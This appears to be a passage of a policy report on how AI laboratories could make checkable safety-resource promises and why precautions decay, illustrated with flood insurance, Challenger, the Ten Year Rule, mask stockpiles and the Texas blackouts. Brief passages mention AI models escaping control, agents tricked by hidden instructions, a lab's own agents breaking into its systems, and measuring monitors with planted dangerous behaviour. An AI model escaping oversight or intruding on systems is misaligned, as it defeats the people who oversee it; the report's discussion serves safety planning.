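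Few laboratories have since made measurable promises about safety resources. Moving employees to safety work, as Anthropic did in 2026, at least gives a company a headcount to report. OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026 are easier to check than its 2023 promise in one respect, because they specify which models and activities the company must monitor. Those requirements determine how much compute is needed, so nobody has to renegotiate a percentage as the company grows.

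### The case against a fixed reserve

A fixed share of compute may be more than safety researchers can use. The New Yorker estimated that OpenAI's promise was potentially worth more than $1 billion, which is $10 million per person per year if spread evenly over four years and about 25 people. Some experiments need that much, but an executive could reasonably have doubted that such a small team would use it all well. That doubt doesn't explain the refusals Kahn describes, since the team was asking for far less than the promised share.

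If safety staff at the invented laboratory with the $10 billion compute budget use only three-fifths of the 5% reserve, the laboratory wastes $200 million a year on idle chips. It can avoid most of this waste by lending the spare chips to other teams, on the condition that safety staff can take them back at short notice. Training runs can usually save their progress and continue later, so an interruption delays the work but does not destroy it.

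For emergencies, a right to interrupt other work is much cheaper than a permanent reserve of compute. Taking 5% of the chips for four weeks costs the invented laboratory about $38 million in displaced work, and only when an emergency happens. A laboratory that owns enough chips can move them to safety work within hours, while experienced people may take 18 months to replace. In a shortage, a safety team usually lacks the authority to claim chips that the company already has. OpenAI's "flex" system made the safety team ask for extra capacity and let managers refuse, whereas a right to interrupt would make the product team ask for an exception.

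Another objection is that compute gets cheaper. If its price fell by 30% a year, money saved for three years would buy almost three times as much. That is a good reason to postpone a large experiment that would be just as useful later, but a poor one to postpone work on a model that customers are using now. A reserve of particular machines also loses value over time, and a safety team left with the oldest chips may be unable to run experiments on the newest models.

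Some companies prefer to do safety work inside the teams that build products. When Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They put more weight on studying models in development than on theories about future ones. One good argument for this approach is that engineers who work on a product find its faults early and can build in safeguards from the start. Another is that a monitoring system is harder to cut than a separate research group if the product cannot run without it.

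But a product team's manager has to weigh each week of safety work against a release date. Perhaps no manager will want to fund research on dangers that the current product does not yet pose. Safety work also becomes harder to count. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers is useful, but it does little to prevent a model from escaping control. If a company can call all such work safety work, it can reach 20% by relabeling what it already does.

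These objections suggest different arrangements for different resources. Daily monitoring should grow automatically with the work it covers. Long-term research needs a modest guaranteed budget and a leader outside the product teams. For emergencies, a laboratory needs a core of experienced staff and the right to interrupt other work, but very few idle chips.

### What a checkable promise has to specify

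OpenAI's 2023 promise specified a percentage and a period but did not define most other terms. The table compares it with a hypothetical version that an outsider could check.

| Term | OpenAI in 2023 | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date", amount not published | All compute the company uses in each quarter |
| Amount and schedule | 20% over four years | At least 5% in every quarter |
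| Quality | Not stated | The same mix of chips as the company's largest training runs |
| What counts | Work on controlling superintelligence, later described as safety across the company | A published list of projects, with product monitoring counted separately |
| Refused requests | Not stated | A written reason within ten days, with a copy to the board |
| Unused compute | Not stated | Other teams may borrow it and must return it within 48 hours |
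| Verification | Not stated | An outside auditor confirms the percentage every quarter |

The base used to calculate a promise matters most for a growing company. If the base is fixed at one date, the promise covers a smaller share of the company's work every year. Using current use as the base lets the promise grow with the company but makes it more expensive, so a cautious company might combine a percentage with a maximum sum.

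Companies treat their total compute as a trade secret, but an auditor can see the real amounts in confidence and publish only the safety staff's percentage. The auditor also needs to see requests that managers refused, because a safety team that used 3% of the compute may have asked for no more, or may have asked for 10% and been turned down.

A promise about staff needs similar detail. A company could commit to a minimum number of people who spend at least four days a week on listed projects, and report how many have been there more than two years. Without the figure for experience, it could replace a whole team with new recruits and report no change. It should also commit to a notice period before closing a team, long enough for staff to write down their methods and train whoever takes over.

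Finally, the promise has to include consequences for falling short. For example, the company might have to add the missing compute plus 10% to the next quarter's allocation, and publish the shortfall. Without such a rule, a company that makes a four-year promise could deliver almost nothing for three years and say that it still intends to catch up in the fourth.

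## Why do precautions weaken when nothing goes wrong?

Precautions can lose funding and attention even when nobody has decided that the danger has passed. Some decline is reasonable, because each year without a disaster should slightly lower the estimated hazard rate. The decline is an error only if protection falls faster than the evidence justifies. Researchers have looked for such errors among homeowners, voters, engineers and bankers.

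### Flood insurance

American flood insurance is useful for studying this question because the federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it in response to a flood, and homeowners decide every year whether to renew. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, followed communities in 2,704 counties from 1990 to 2007. In communities hit by a large flood, the number of policies per person rose by 8% that year and peaked the next year at 9% above its earlier level. It then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer detectable.

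The danger had probably not changed, since Gallagher found no sign that a flood in one year altered the chance of another in the next. Residents who know the local history should also learn little from a new flood. In a town with five floods in 50 years, a sixth the next year raises the estimated yearly rate only from 10% to 11.8%. Someone who knows about only the last ten years, which had one flood, would raise their estimate from 10% to 18%. Gallagher found that insurance purchases rose more sharply after a flood and then fell faster than they would if homeowners gave equal weight to the whole record.

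Homeowners may forget old floods, but a community can also lose that knowledge without anyone forgetting, because residents move away and newcomers may never hear about the floods. Gallagher reproduced the rise and fall in flood insurance purchases with a model in which residents know only about floods since they arrived. Purchases fell back quickly in growing communities and stayed fairly high in shrinking ones, which fits this explanation, but counties with many newcomers showed no clear difference.

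A legal requirement explains part of the decline. Households in high-risk areas that accept federal disaster grants have to buy flood insurance. In *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities*, Kousky (2016) found that purchases in the Atlantic and Gulf coast states from 2001 to 2010 rose by 7.2% in the year after a hurricane, but the effect was gone within three years. Voluntary purchases rose by only 1.5% once Kousky accounted for the policies that aid recipients had to buy.

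People can also keep up a precaution for a long time, as some property owners in New York did after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, found that the increase in flood insurance inside the official flood zone vanished after three years, when the legal requirement to hold it ended. Just outside the zone, where insurance was voluntary and cheap, the increase lasted for a decade or more. About 30% of the buildings within 250 metres of the zone had flooded, and many of their owners had probably thought they were safe. They learned from the flooding that they were at risk, whereas people inside the zone may have already known this or been unable to afford the premiums.

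Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke studied places across the country where flood insurance is voluntary and found that take-up rose 7% in the year after a flood disaster, but the increase disappeared after five years. This rise and fall appears in several datasets, but researchers disagree about how much of it comes from changing beliefs.

### Voters and preparedness

Elected officials have their own reason to neglect precautions. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined county results from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal spending records. Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per resident gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, while spending on preparedness produced no detectable gain.

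Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. An extra dollar might prevent less, because governments may already have chosen the most urgent projects. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

Voters rewarded disaster relief only when it went directly to individuals, and gave no credit for collective relief such as clearing debris. This doesn't fit the usual reading that voters are short-sighted. They may instead have been rewarding money they received.

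*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults in which 69% preferred to prioritise prevention and 20% relief. A follow-up survey of 2,104 people in 2023, when Covid was less prominent, also found strong support for prevention. The respondents were not a random sample, and it is easy to favour prevention in a survey. But ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures, which suggests that the support is real. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters rarely hear what officials have spent on prevention, and so cannot reward them for it.

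The US federal government spent $1.41 per person on preparedness, excluding grants for firefighting, in the three years before the 1988 election, but only $0.53 before the 2004 election. Disaster damage per person rose from $45 to $116 between those periods, so a falling hazard does not explain the drop in spending. Healy and Malhotra attribute the drop late in this period to a shift towards terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Including the firefighting grants, most of which were related to terrorism, raises the 2004 figure to $3.55. Moving money to a newly visible threat can be sensible, but to know whether it was, officials would have to compare how much harm a dollar prevents in each use.

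### Near-misses

Near-misses, in which luck prevents a failure, can make people less careful, as Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*. They asked students and NASA staff to judge a spacecraft project manager who had skipped some checks. Participants rated the manager about as highly when the mission survived by luck as when nothing went wrong, and lower when it failed, although the manager's decisions were the same in all three cases.

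In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Everyone received the same failure data, but one group also received a paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group was more willing to drive on. Its members could calculate the same odds as everyone else but felt safer.

Expertise offers limited protection against this effect. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) extended the work to storms and floods. Both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near-miss, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. In a later experiment, described in PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, pilots gave similar ratings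 to colleagues who had a close call and colleagues whose flights were uneventful.

These experiments mostly used invented scenarios, where participants lose nothing by answering carelessly. But Meyer (2012), in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes*, gave participants in two experiments a financial incentive to learn how much to invest in hurricane protection, and they still learned poorly.

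A near-miss can be good news if a backup worked as designed, but it is bad news if the outcome depended on something nobody controlled, such as a hurricane weakening just before it reached a city. If an organisation has five near-misses, each with a 10% chance of becoming a disaster, it has a 59% chance of escaping all five, so a clean record is unremarkable. An investigator can tell which kind of near-miss occurred by asking what prevented the disaster and how often that would work again.

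Using American airline data from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines became safer after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that looked harmless (reported in Claims Journal, *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed*, 2015). Someone therefore has to point out the danger in a harmless-looking event before an organisation will learn from it.

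### How ordinary work moves towards an accident

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured everyday work as taking place inside three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can manage, and crossing the third leads to accidents.

Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overload. Together these pressures move work closer to the point where accidents happen. People notice costs and effort every day, but they rarely see how close an accident is. When a shortcut causes no harm, it becomes the normal way of working, and the next shortcut starts from there.

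Several layers of protection can make it harder to notice that precautions are weakening, because weakening one layer usually has no visible effect. Suppose four independent checks each catch 90% of dangerous events. One event in 10,000 gets past all four. If each team relies on the others and lets its own check weaken until it catches only 70%, about one event in 123 gets through. With ten dangerous events a year, the expected time between disasters falls from 1,000 years to about 12, but the organisation still has a 44% chance of going ten years without a disaster.

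In 2006, Kim Vicente and Klaus Christoffersen compared Rasmussen's predictions with the official inquiry into the contaminated drinking water that killed seven people in Walkerton, Ontario, in 2000. The predictions fitted the inquiry's findings well, including cost pressure and routine violations that had caused no visible harm for years. But this is a weak test, because people who already know about an accident can usually find shortcuts that preceded it. Many organisations that take similar shortcuts have no accident, so nobody holds an inquiry into them.

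Other researchers have studied aircraft carriers and nuclear power stations that ran for long periods with very few serious accidents. Their work suggests that organisations can resist the movement Rasmussen described. Rasmussen recommended making the accident boundary visible to the people doing the work.

Some shortcuts save time without reducing safety, such as dropping a check that catches nothing the other checks miss. An organisation can test a shortcut by planting harmless faults and comparing how many each layer catches before and after the change. A cheaper process that catches as many faults as the old one is more efficient, but if it catches fewer, the change has reduced the safety margin.

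### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joint. Engineers had designed it so that hot gas would never damage the rings, but they found damage as early as the shuttle's second flight, in 1981.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to describe how engineers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-rings. When they first found damage, they investigated, identified a plausible cause and calculated that a ring would still seal with more damage than they had seen. They classified the problem as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. They then expected similar damage on later flights. When worse damage appeared, they explained that too and accepted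 a wider range, each time starting from their previous decision instead of from the original design.

In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed the safety rules, and the official procedures helped make the damage look normal. She was disputing the view that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. The problem she described is harder to fix than deliberate rule-breaking, because an auditor looking for broken rules would have found few.

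It was reasonable for the engineers to learn from successful flights, but they inferred too much from them. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the earlier flights by temperature. Heat had damaged rings on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, but on all four of the colder ones. The discussion before the launch had concentrated on flights with damage, which hid this pattern. The launch would also be much colder than any before it, so the earlier successes came from conditions that no longer applied.

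The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against it, and their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice. These engineers, at least, had not come to see the danger as normal. An organisation needs outsiders to question a danger that everybody inside has come to accept, but when staff see the danger and are overruled, they need the authority to stop a launch.

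Vaughan's account gained support in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. Investigators found that NASA had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter because earlier shuttles had survived them. Vaughan worked with the investigators, so this was not a fully independent test. Like the Walkerton study, it also has the weakness of starting from a disaster. A stronger test would follow many programmes that accept unexpected faults and count how often their confidence turns out to be wrong.

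### Disaster myopia in banking

The economists Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring gave a similar explanation for reckless lending in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (1986). Banks had lent heavily to developing countries in the 1970s, and many of the loans went bad after Mexico announced in 1982 that it could not keep up its payments.

Bankers see ordinary defaults often enough to estimate their likelihood fairly well. But Guttentag and Herring argued that bankers judge the risk of rare shocks partly by how easily they can remember the last one. As that memory fades, their estimate of the risk falls, and once the estimate drops below some threshold, they treat the probability as zero. They then accept thinner safety margins, and the years without a shock seem to justify that decision.

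In 2004, Allen Berger and Gregory Udell found evidence, in data from 1980 to 2000, that American banks lent more freely as more time passed since their last bout of bad loans. The reason may have been that experienced loan officers had left, which resembles the turnover explanation for flood insurance.

Bankers may lend carelessly even when they understand the danger, because they expect a government rescue or expect to collect a bonus and leave before the loans fail. To separate error from incentive, Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong examined how 400 people who worked with mortgage securities bought and sold their own homes in the years before the 2008 crisis (*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, 2014). If these people had known that house prices were about to collapse, they should have sold or at least avoided buying. On average they did neither, which suggests that many of them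 believed in the boom. Bad incentives may still have discouraged them from looking for evidence against it.

### How much of this applies to AI companies?

None of these researchers studied an AI company. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to the AI industry in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He argued that companies were trusting AI agents with more and more because earlier use had caused no disaster, even though attackers could still trick the agents with hidden instructions. His essay describes a plausible pattern but does not measure how common it is.

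The decline in flood insurance is weak evidence of how much or how quickly a laboratory's precautions would weaken. Homeowners spend their own money to insure against a hazard that stays roughly constant, while a laboratory employs specialists to watch one that may grow with every model. The finding about turnover is more useful, because a young company can replace much of its staff within a few years, and newcomers who never saw a past incident may not understand why a tiresome safeguard exists. The voting studies apply mainly to government institutes, whose budgets depend on elected officials.

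The near-miss experiments and the shuttle cases are the closest match to AI companies, since they involve technical staff interpreting ambiguous warnings under time pressure. AI companies also resemble banks in that they can earn more by reducing their safety margins. But an AI company can record almost everything its models do and repeat a test thousands of times, whereas NASA had flown only 24 shuttle missions before the Challenger accident. AI companies therefore have less excuse for guessing whether their safeguards still work, though someone has to review the records.

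OpenAI tightened its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, much as homeowners buy insurance after a flood. One response to one incident cannot show whether the monitoring will weaken later, and only a few months have passed. An outsider with access could track this by recording how many exceptions managers grant, how long staff spend on each alarm and what share of deliberately planted dangerous behaviour the system catches. More exceptions and a falling catch rate would suggest that the monitoring was weakening. If it became cheaper to run while the catch rate held steady, the likely reason would be better engineering, as with Anthropic's cheaper filters.

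Repeated false alarms can lead staff to stop investigating alarms. Suppose one alarm in 500 is real. The chance that the first 200 are all false is 67%, so staff will probably see at least 200 false alarms before a real one. It would be a mistake for them to stop investigating, even though they would be right to conclude that most alarms are false.

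## What happened to earlier preparedness programmes?

Governments have several times let a precaution lapse, or left one unfinished, a few years before they needed it. In five cases, official inquiries, auditors, reporters and historians have documented who made the decisions and roughly how much money was at stake.

### Britain's Ten Year Rule, 1919–1932

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to budget on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. In 1928 ministers made this "Ten Year Rule" self-renewing, so that the ten years restarted every day until a government cancelled the rule. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, warned that nobody could ever be sure of ten years of peace.

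The armed services cost about £190 million in 1921–22 and about £100 million in 1932. Prices also fell over those years, so the real cut was probably nearer a fifth than a half. Successive cabinets made the cut under Treasury pressure, because they wanted balanced budgets and because most of the country could not bear to think about another war. They had adopted the rule only nine months after the First World War ended.

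Japan's attacks on Manchuria and Shanghai led the service chiefs to demand an end to the rule, and the cabinet cancelled it in 1932. Serious rearmament took much longer. According to Gibbs's *Grand Strategy*, part of Britain's official history of the Second World War, ministers first tried to complete outdated programmes from the 1920s. They did not ask for plans suited to the new dangers until July 1935, and they approved them in early 1936. *The fourth arm of defence*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, reports that spending on the services rose from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39, the last financial year before war began in September 1939.

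Historians disagree about how much of Britain's weakness the Ten Year Rule caused. They long believed that it had given the Treasury control of defence spending from the start. Ferris (1987) argued in *Treasury Control, the Ten Year Rule and British Service Policies, 1919-1924* that the rule had little effect before 1924. The services' budget for 1921–22, for example, was far above the £135 million that the Treasury considered normal for peacetime. In *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26*, Ferris (1989) concluded that the Treasury gained control in the middle of the decade. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, thinks that historians have exaggerated the rule's effect even for the later 1920s. He also disputes the charge that Churchill, who as chancellor had pressed for the self-renewing version of the rule, created the weaknesses he complained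 about in the 1930s.

Gibbs blames the gaps in Britain's defences on the Ten Year Rule, the hopeful foreign policy that made it acceptable, and a shortage of money that the Depression made worse. Given its hopes and its debts, the government would probably have cut defence even without the rule. The rule mainly gave the Treasury an argument that was hard to answer, because a general who wanted more money had to show that a great war was less than ten years away.

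The rule was a fairly accurate forecast. War came in September 1939, so the assumption of ten years without a major war was correct on every day from August 1919 until late summer 1929, including the day in 1928 when ministers made it self-renewing. It was wrong only for its last two and a half years. But because the ten-year period restarted every day, it never got shorter, and in 1931 the services were still planning as if they had ten years when they had eight.

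### Masks in the American stockpile

The United States government keeps medicines and equipment for emergencies in its Strategic National Stockpile. In 2006 it bought 104 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles, and it released about three-quarters of its N95s during the 2009 influenza pandemic. The Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked* reports that a federally backed task force and the manufacturers' trade association both recommended replacing them. The stockpile's director co-wrote *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain* (Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2017), which repeated an estimate that health workers would need 1.7 to 3.5 billion N95s in a severe influenza pandemic and warned that foreign suppliers might stop exporting them.

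The whole stockpile had a budget of about $600 million a year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020). Maintaining a supply of 100 million unexpired masks would have taken a small part of that, about $20 million a year plus storage, assuming a price of a dollar each and a shelf life of five years.

Accounts differ on who was to blame for the shortage. ProPublica attributes it to spending cuts that Republicans in Congress forced on the Obama administration. The Independent reports ProPublica's calculation that the stockpile would have received $321 million more by the end of Obama's presidency if Congress had kept funding at the 2010 level. The Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent* points out that neither the Obama nor the Trump administration replaced the masks.

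GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) found that in most years since 2009 Congress gave the Strategic National Stockpile at least as much as the administration had requested. The requests were often too low. Until 2018 the stockpile belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), officials there told auditors that they could not ask for more without taking money from the agency's other programmes.

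Stockpile managers could not afford everything, so they favoured drugs and vaccines that nobody could buy on the open market. About three-quarters of the $4.8 billion that the government committed to ordinary stockpile purchases from 2015 to 2021 went on anthrax and smallpox, and from 2015 to 2019 it made no single purchase of protective equipment worth more than $1 million. The choice was defensible because hospitals buy masks every week, whereas a company that makes anthrax vaccine may stop if the government does not order any. But it depended on masks still being for sale in an emergency, and in a pandemic every hospital in the world wants them at once.

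By December 2019, ten years after the previous pandemic, the stockpile held 12.6 million N95s, less than 1% of the lower estimate of need. Fortune (2020) reported that the government placed its first bulk order on 12 March 2020 and that large deliveries were not due until the end of April. Some hospitals gave each worker one mask to last for days, and others bought masks from paint shops and beauty salons. Some officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) that they had received ten-year-old masks with dry rot.

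Restocking after 2009 would have helped less than critics suggest. Even 104 million masks would have met only 3% to 6% of the estimated need. They would have given hospitals some time while factories increased production, a substantial benefit for $20 million a year, but would not have prevented the shortage.

### California's mobile hospitals

In 2006, when experts were warning that bird flu might cause a pandemic, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger persuaded California to spend more than $200 million on its own reserve of emergency medical supplies. The state bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals, 2,400 ventilators, 50 million N95 masks and kits for another 21,000 beds, according to a 2020 investigation by the news organisation Reveal, published in the Los Angeles Times.

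Storage and maintenance cost no more than $5.8 million a year. Governor Jerry Brown's administration and the legislature stopped paying in 2011, when they faced a deficit of $26 billion. The saving closed about 0.02% of it. The cut came five years after the bird flu scare and two years after an influenza pandemic that was milder than many people had feared. The state gave ventilators and other equipment to local hospitals and health agencies but no money to maintain them, and it let the masks expire.

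By the time Covid arrived nine years later, California had saved about $52 million. In April 2020 it agreed to pay one manufacturer $3.30 for each N95. At that price, the savings would have bought about 16 million masks. The state also handed out 21 million old N95s from its own reserve, many of them expired, so the neglected stock still had some value.

The hospitals themselves might have made little difference at first, because California was short of masks, working ventilators and trained staff before it was short of beds. In the spring of 2020 the state spent about $12 million converting a basketball arena in Sacramento into an emergency hospital, which treated nine patients in ten weeks.

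### British pandemic planning after Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 about 950 people from the British government, the health service and local agencies spent three days rehearsing an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. Officials concluded that the country's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic, and they listed 22 lessons. A smaller exercise earlier that year, called Alice, rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, and drew attention to quarantine and contact tracing.

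Acting on most of the lessons required officials' time more than equipment, and the government published no yearly figure for it. From 2018, about nine years after the 2009 pandemic, ministers moved many of the officials to prepare for another possible emergency, Britain leaving the European Union without an agreement. By June 2020 the government had completed eight of the 22 actions. Some ministers later argued that the work on Europe had also helped with Covid by training staff for emergencies and teaching officials more about the supply of medicines.

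In its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The national strategy dated from 2011 and was written for influenza. Planners assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so they concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. The government more or less abandoned the strategy when Covid arrived. More than 235,000 people in Britain had died with the disease by the end of 2023, and the inquiry thought that better preparation might have avoided some of the harm to people and some of the financial cost.

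The inquiry did not estimate the number of those avoidable deaths, and the interruption to the work can explain only some of them. Most of the 22 lessons concerned a plan for influenza. Even if officials had acted on every lesson, Britain would still have lacked a system for testing and tracing on the scale it needed in March 2020.

### Texas power plants

Freezing weather in February 2011 disabled equipment at power plants across Texas, and the grid operator cut off 3.2 million customers in rotation to keep the system running. The federal energy regulator, FERC, and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated together and recommended insulation, heaters and windbreaks. They also found that the state had made similar recommendations after a freeze in 1989. The earlier recommendations were voluntary, and plants had let the measures lapse.

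The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated in 2021 that protecting Texas's gas-fired plants would cost less than $100 million in total, and protecting gas wells perhaps $85 million to $200 million a year. It judged that spending up to $430 million a year would be justified. The break-even rule gives this figure for a hazard rate of 10% a year, a loss of $4.3 billion in missing electricity, and protection that works completely.

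Texas never required power plants to install equipment for cold weather, so there was no requirement to cut. After the 2011 report, legislators asked for better information about plants' plans for cold weather but left the decision about equipment to the owners. Owners had a reason to act, because a plant that kept running during a shortage could sell power at up to $9,000 per megawatt-hour. But such a shortage might come once in ten years, and the owner would bear almost none of the harm to households that lost power. Fading memory cannot explain the legislators' choice, because they made it within months of the blackouts.

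In February 2021 a longer freeze left more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses without power. The state counted 246 deaths, and estimates of the economic loss ran from $80 billion to $130 billion. The grid came within five minutes of a collapse that could have lasted for weeks. FERC and NERC investigated again and attributed 44% of the unplanned failures at power plants in the affected region to frozen equipment and another 31% to fuel problems, mostly with natural gas. Plants would therefore have needed protected gas supplies as well as insulation. That June, Texas made winter protection compulsory for power plants.

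### The figures compared

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Who cut it or failed to act | Time since the last scare | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British armed forces | About £190 million in 1921–22, £100 million in 1932 | Cabinets and the Treasury | 9 months | War in 1939, 7 years after the rule ended |
| American N95 masks | Roughly $20 million for 100 million masks | Congress, two administrations and stockpile managers | Up to 10 years | Covid in 2020, with 12.6 million masks in stock |
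| California's medical reserve | Up to $5.8 million | Governor and legislature | 2 years | Covid, 9 years after the cut |
| British pandemic planning | No published figure, mainly staff time | Ministers, who moved the staff | About 9 years | Covid, with 8 of 22 actions complete |
| Texas winter protection | Less than $100 million in total for gas plants, $85–200 million a year for wells | Legislators and plant owners | Less than 1 year | Blackouts in 2021, 246 deaths |

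Forgetting does not explain all of these failures, because several came soon after a disaster. Britain cut its forces and Texas declined to act while the last disaster was still fresh, and California closed its reserve two years after a pandemic. Only the American masks and the British planning were neglected during a long quiet period, and competition for money or staff was a large part of the reason in both cases. Michael Burgess, a doctor and Republican member of Congress, told PBS that a request for mask money before Covid would have met "a lot of blank stares". That fits the finding that voters do not reward spending on preparedness.

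The precautions do not seem to have been unaffordable either. All except the British armed forces cost little compared with the budgets they were part of. A small cost may even make a programme easier to close, because few people depend on the money or will defend it.

### How the failures differed

The weakness of the Ten Year Rule was that its deadline kept moving. A laboratory can make the same mistake if it assumes every January that a dangerous capability is three years away. It could instead set a fixed date and start preparing early enough to finish by then. After cancelling the rule, Britain took almost four years to approve suitable plans, and then needed more time to build the aircraft and ships.

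There was also a good argument for waiting. Since the programmes of the 1920s were obsolete by 1933, spending more on them would have bought many weapons that Britain soon had to replace. Factories, designers and skilled workers would have stayed useful longer than the weapons, and by the late 1930s shortages of skilled labour and factory space were slowing Britain's rearmament.

Masks expire even if nobody uses them, so those bought once with emergency money have to be replaced a few years later, and no regular budget covers the replacements. Hospitals could use ageing masks before they expire, but GAO reports that the stockpile has no legal authority to sell its goods, so it has to pay the full cost of replacing them. AI safeguards also become outdated, because a filter built for one model may miss what the next model can do.

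Nobody was responsible for some of the upkeep. Federal law required an annual review of what the American stockpile should contain, but the responsible office skipped the reviews for 2017, 2018 and 2019 while it was reorganising the expert group that had managed them. Officials told GAO that nobody had been given the job in the meantime. California's ventilators went to hospitals that had not asked to take on the maintenance costs. This kind of neglect can persist after a disaster. In a later audit, GAO found that the stockpile's main guidance document dated from 2014 and did not name the agency now in charge.

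In Britain and Texas, investigators identified the main weaknesses years in advance but had no power to make anyone follow their recommendations, which then competed with everything else that ministers or plant owners had to do. Requiring the recipients to accept or refuse each recommendation publicly by a fixed date would be a better remedy than making all such advice binding, since some of it is wrong or too expensive. The Covid inquiry similarly asked the government to publish the findings of each exercise within three months and a plan of action within six.

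Finally, an organisation can prepare diligently for the wrong threat. In 2019 an international index of health security ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness and Britain second. The American shortage of Covid tests is an example of this mistake. The Inspector General found that American exercises had assumed an influenza whose victims doctors could identify by their symptoms, so planners saw no need to store testing supplies. Covid also spread through people who had no symptoms. The mask shortage is not an example, because an influenza pandemic would have used up the masks as well.

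It is especially hard to predict which threat to prepare for with AI. A laboratory may build excellent filters against biological weapons and then have its own AI agents break into its systems. This strengthens the case for resources that work against many dangers, such as experienced investigators and the right to interrupt other work.

### Precautions that people were right to end

All five cases ended in disaster, which is why people know them. Suppose governments abandon 100 programmes, each guarding against a different hazard with a 2% chance of striking in any year. After ten years, about 18 of the 100 hazards will have struck. Inquiries will examine only those 18 cases, and a reader of their reports could easily conclude that abandoning a precaution nearly always ends badly.

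Warnings that came true are easy to find in hindsight, as the shortcuts at Walkerton were, but officials also received warnings about dangers that never arrived. The five cases are therefore good evidence of how precautions lapse, but very weak evidence of how often ending one is a mistake. An estimate of how often would also have to include precautions that governments ended without harm and long-lived successes such as Dutch flood protection.

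The last smallpox outbreak in the United States was in 1949, but doctors went on routinely vaccinating millions of children a year. The vaccine was more dangerous than most, and in 1968 it killed nine Americans. Protection against smallpox, including checks on travellers, cost the country about $150 million that year. Meanwhile, an international campaign was eliminating the disease abroad, so travellers were becoming less likely to bring it in. Federal health officials stopped recommending routine vaccination in 1971, six years before the last natural case anywhere in the world.

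The government had good evidence that the threat from smallpox was shrinking, while the British cabinet of 1928 did not have such evidence about war. The government also kept some vaccine in reserve. It still buys smallpox vaccine for its stockpile in case of an attack, and in 2022 it supplied some against mpox, a related disease. It ended the expensive and harmful part of the precaution and kept a cheaper part that it could expand again.

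The US swine flu campaign of 1976 shows the harm that can come from the opposite error, acting against a threat that does not arrive. In February, an influenza virus that seemed related to the deadly 1918 strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million. Doctors vaccinated more than 40 million people from October, but no pandemic came. The government stopped the campaign in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies estimated the added risk at about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies more than 400 cases.

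Ford's advisers had reason to be alarmed in March, and the absence of a pandemic does not prove them wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the government, criticises them for combining two choices, whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it to everyone, and for not settling what evidence would make them reconsider. Some experts had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, which is like paying a smaller sum to stay ready. Others replied that influenza could spread faster than doctors could vaccinate.

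That objection was serious in March but weaker by October, because the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak and nobody had found the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix. The vaccine was ready by then, and the government could have kept it in storage.

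## How does competition weaken safety commitments?

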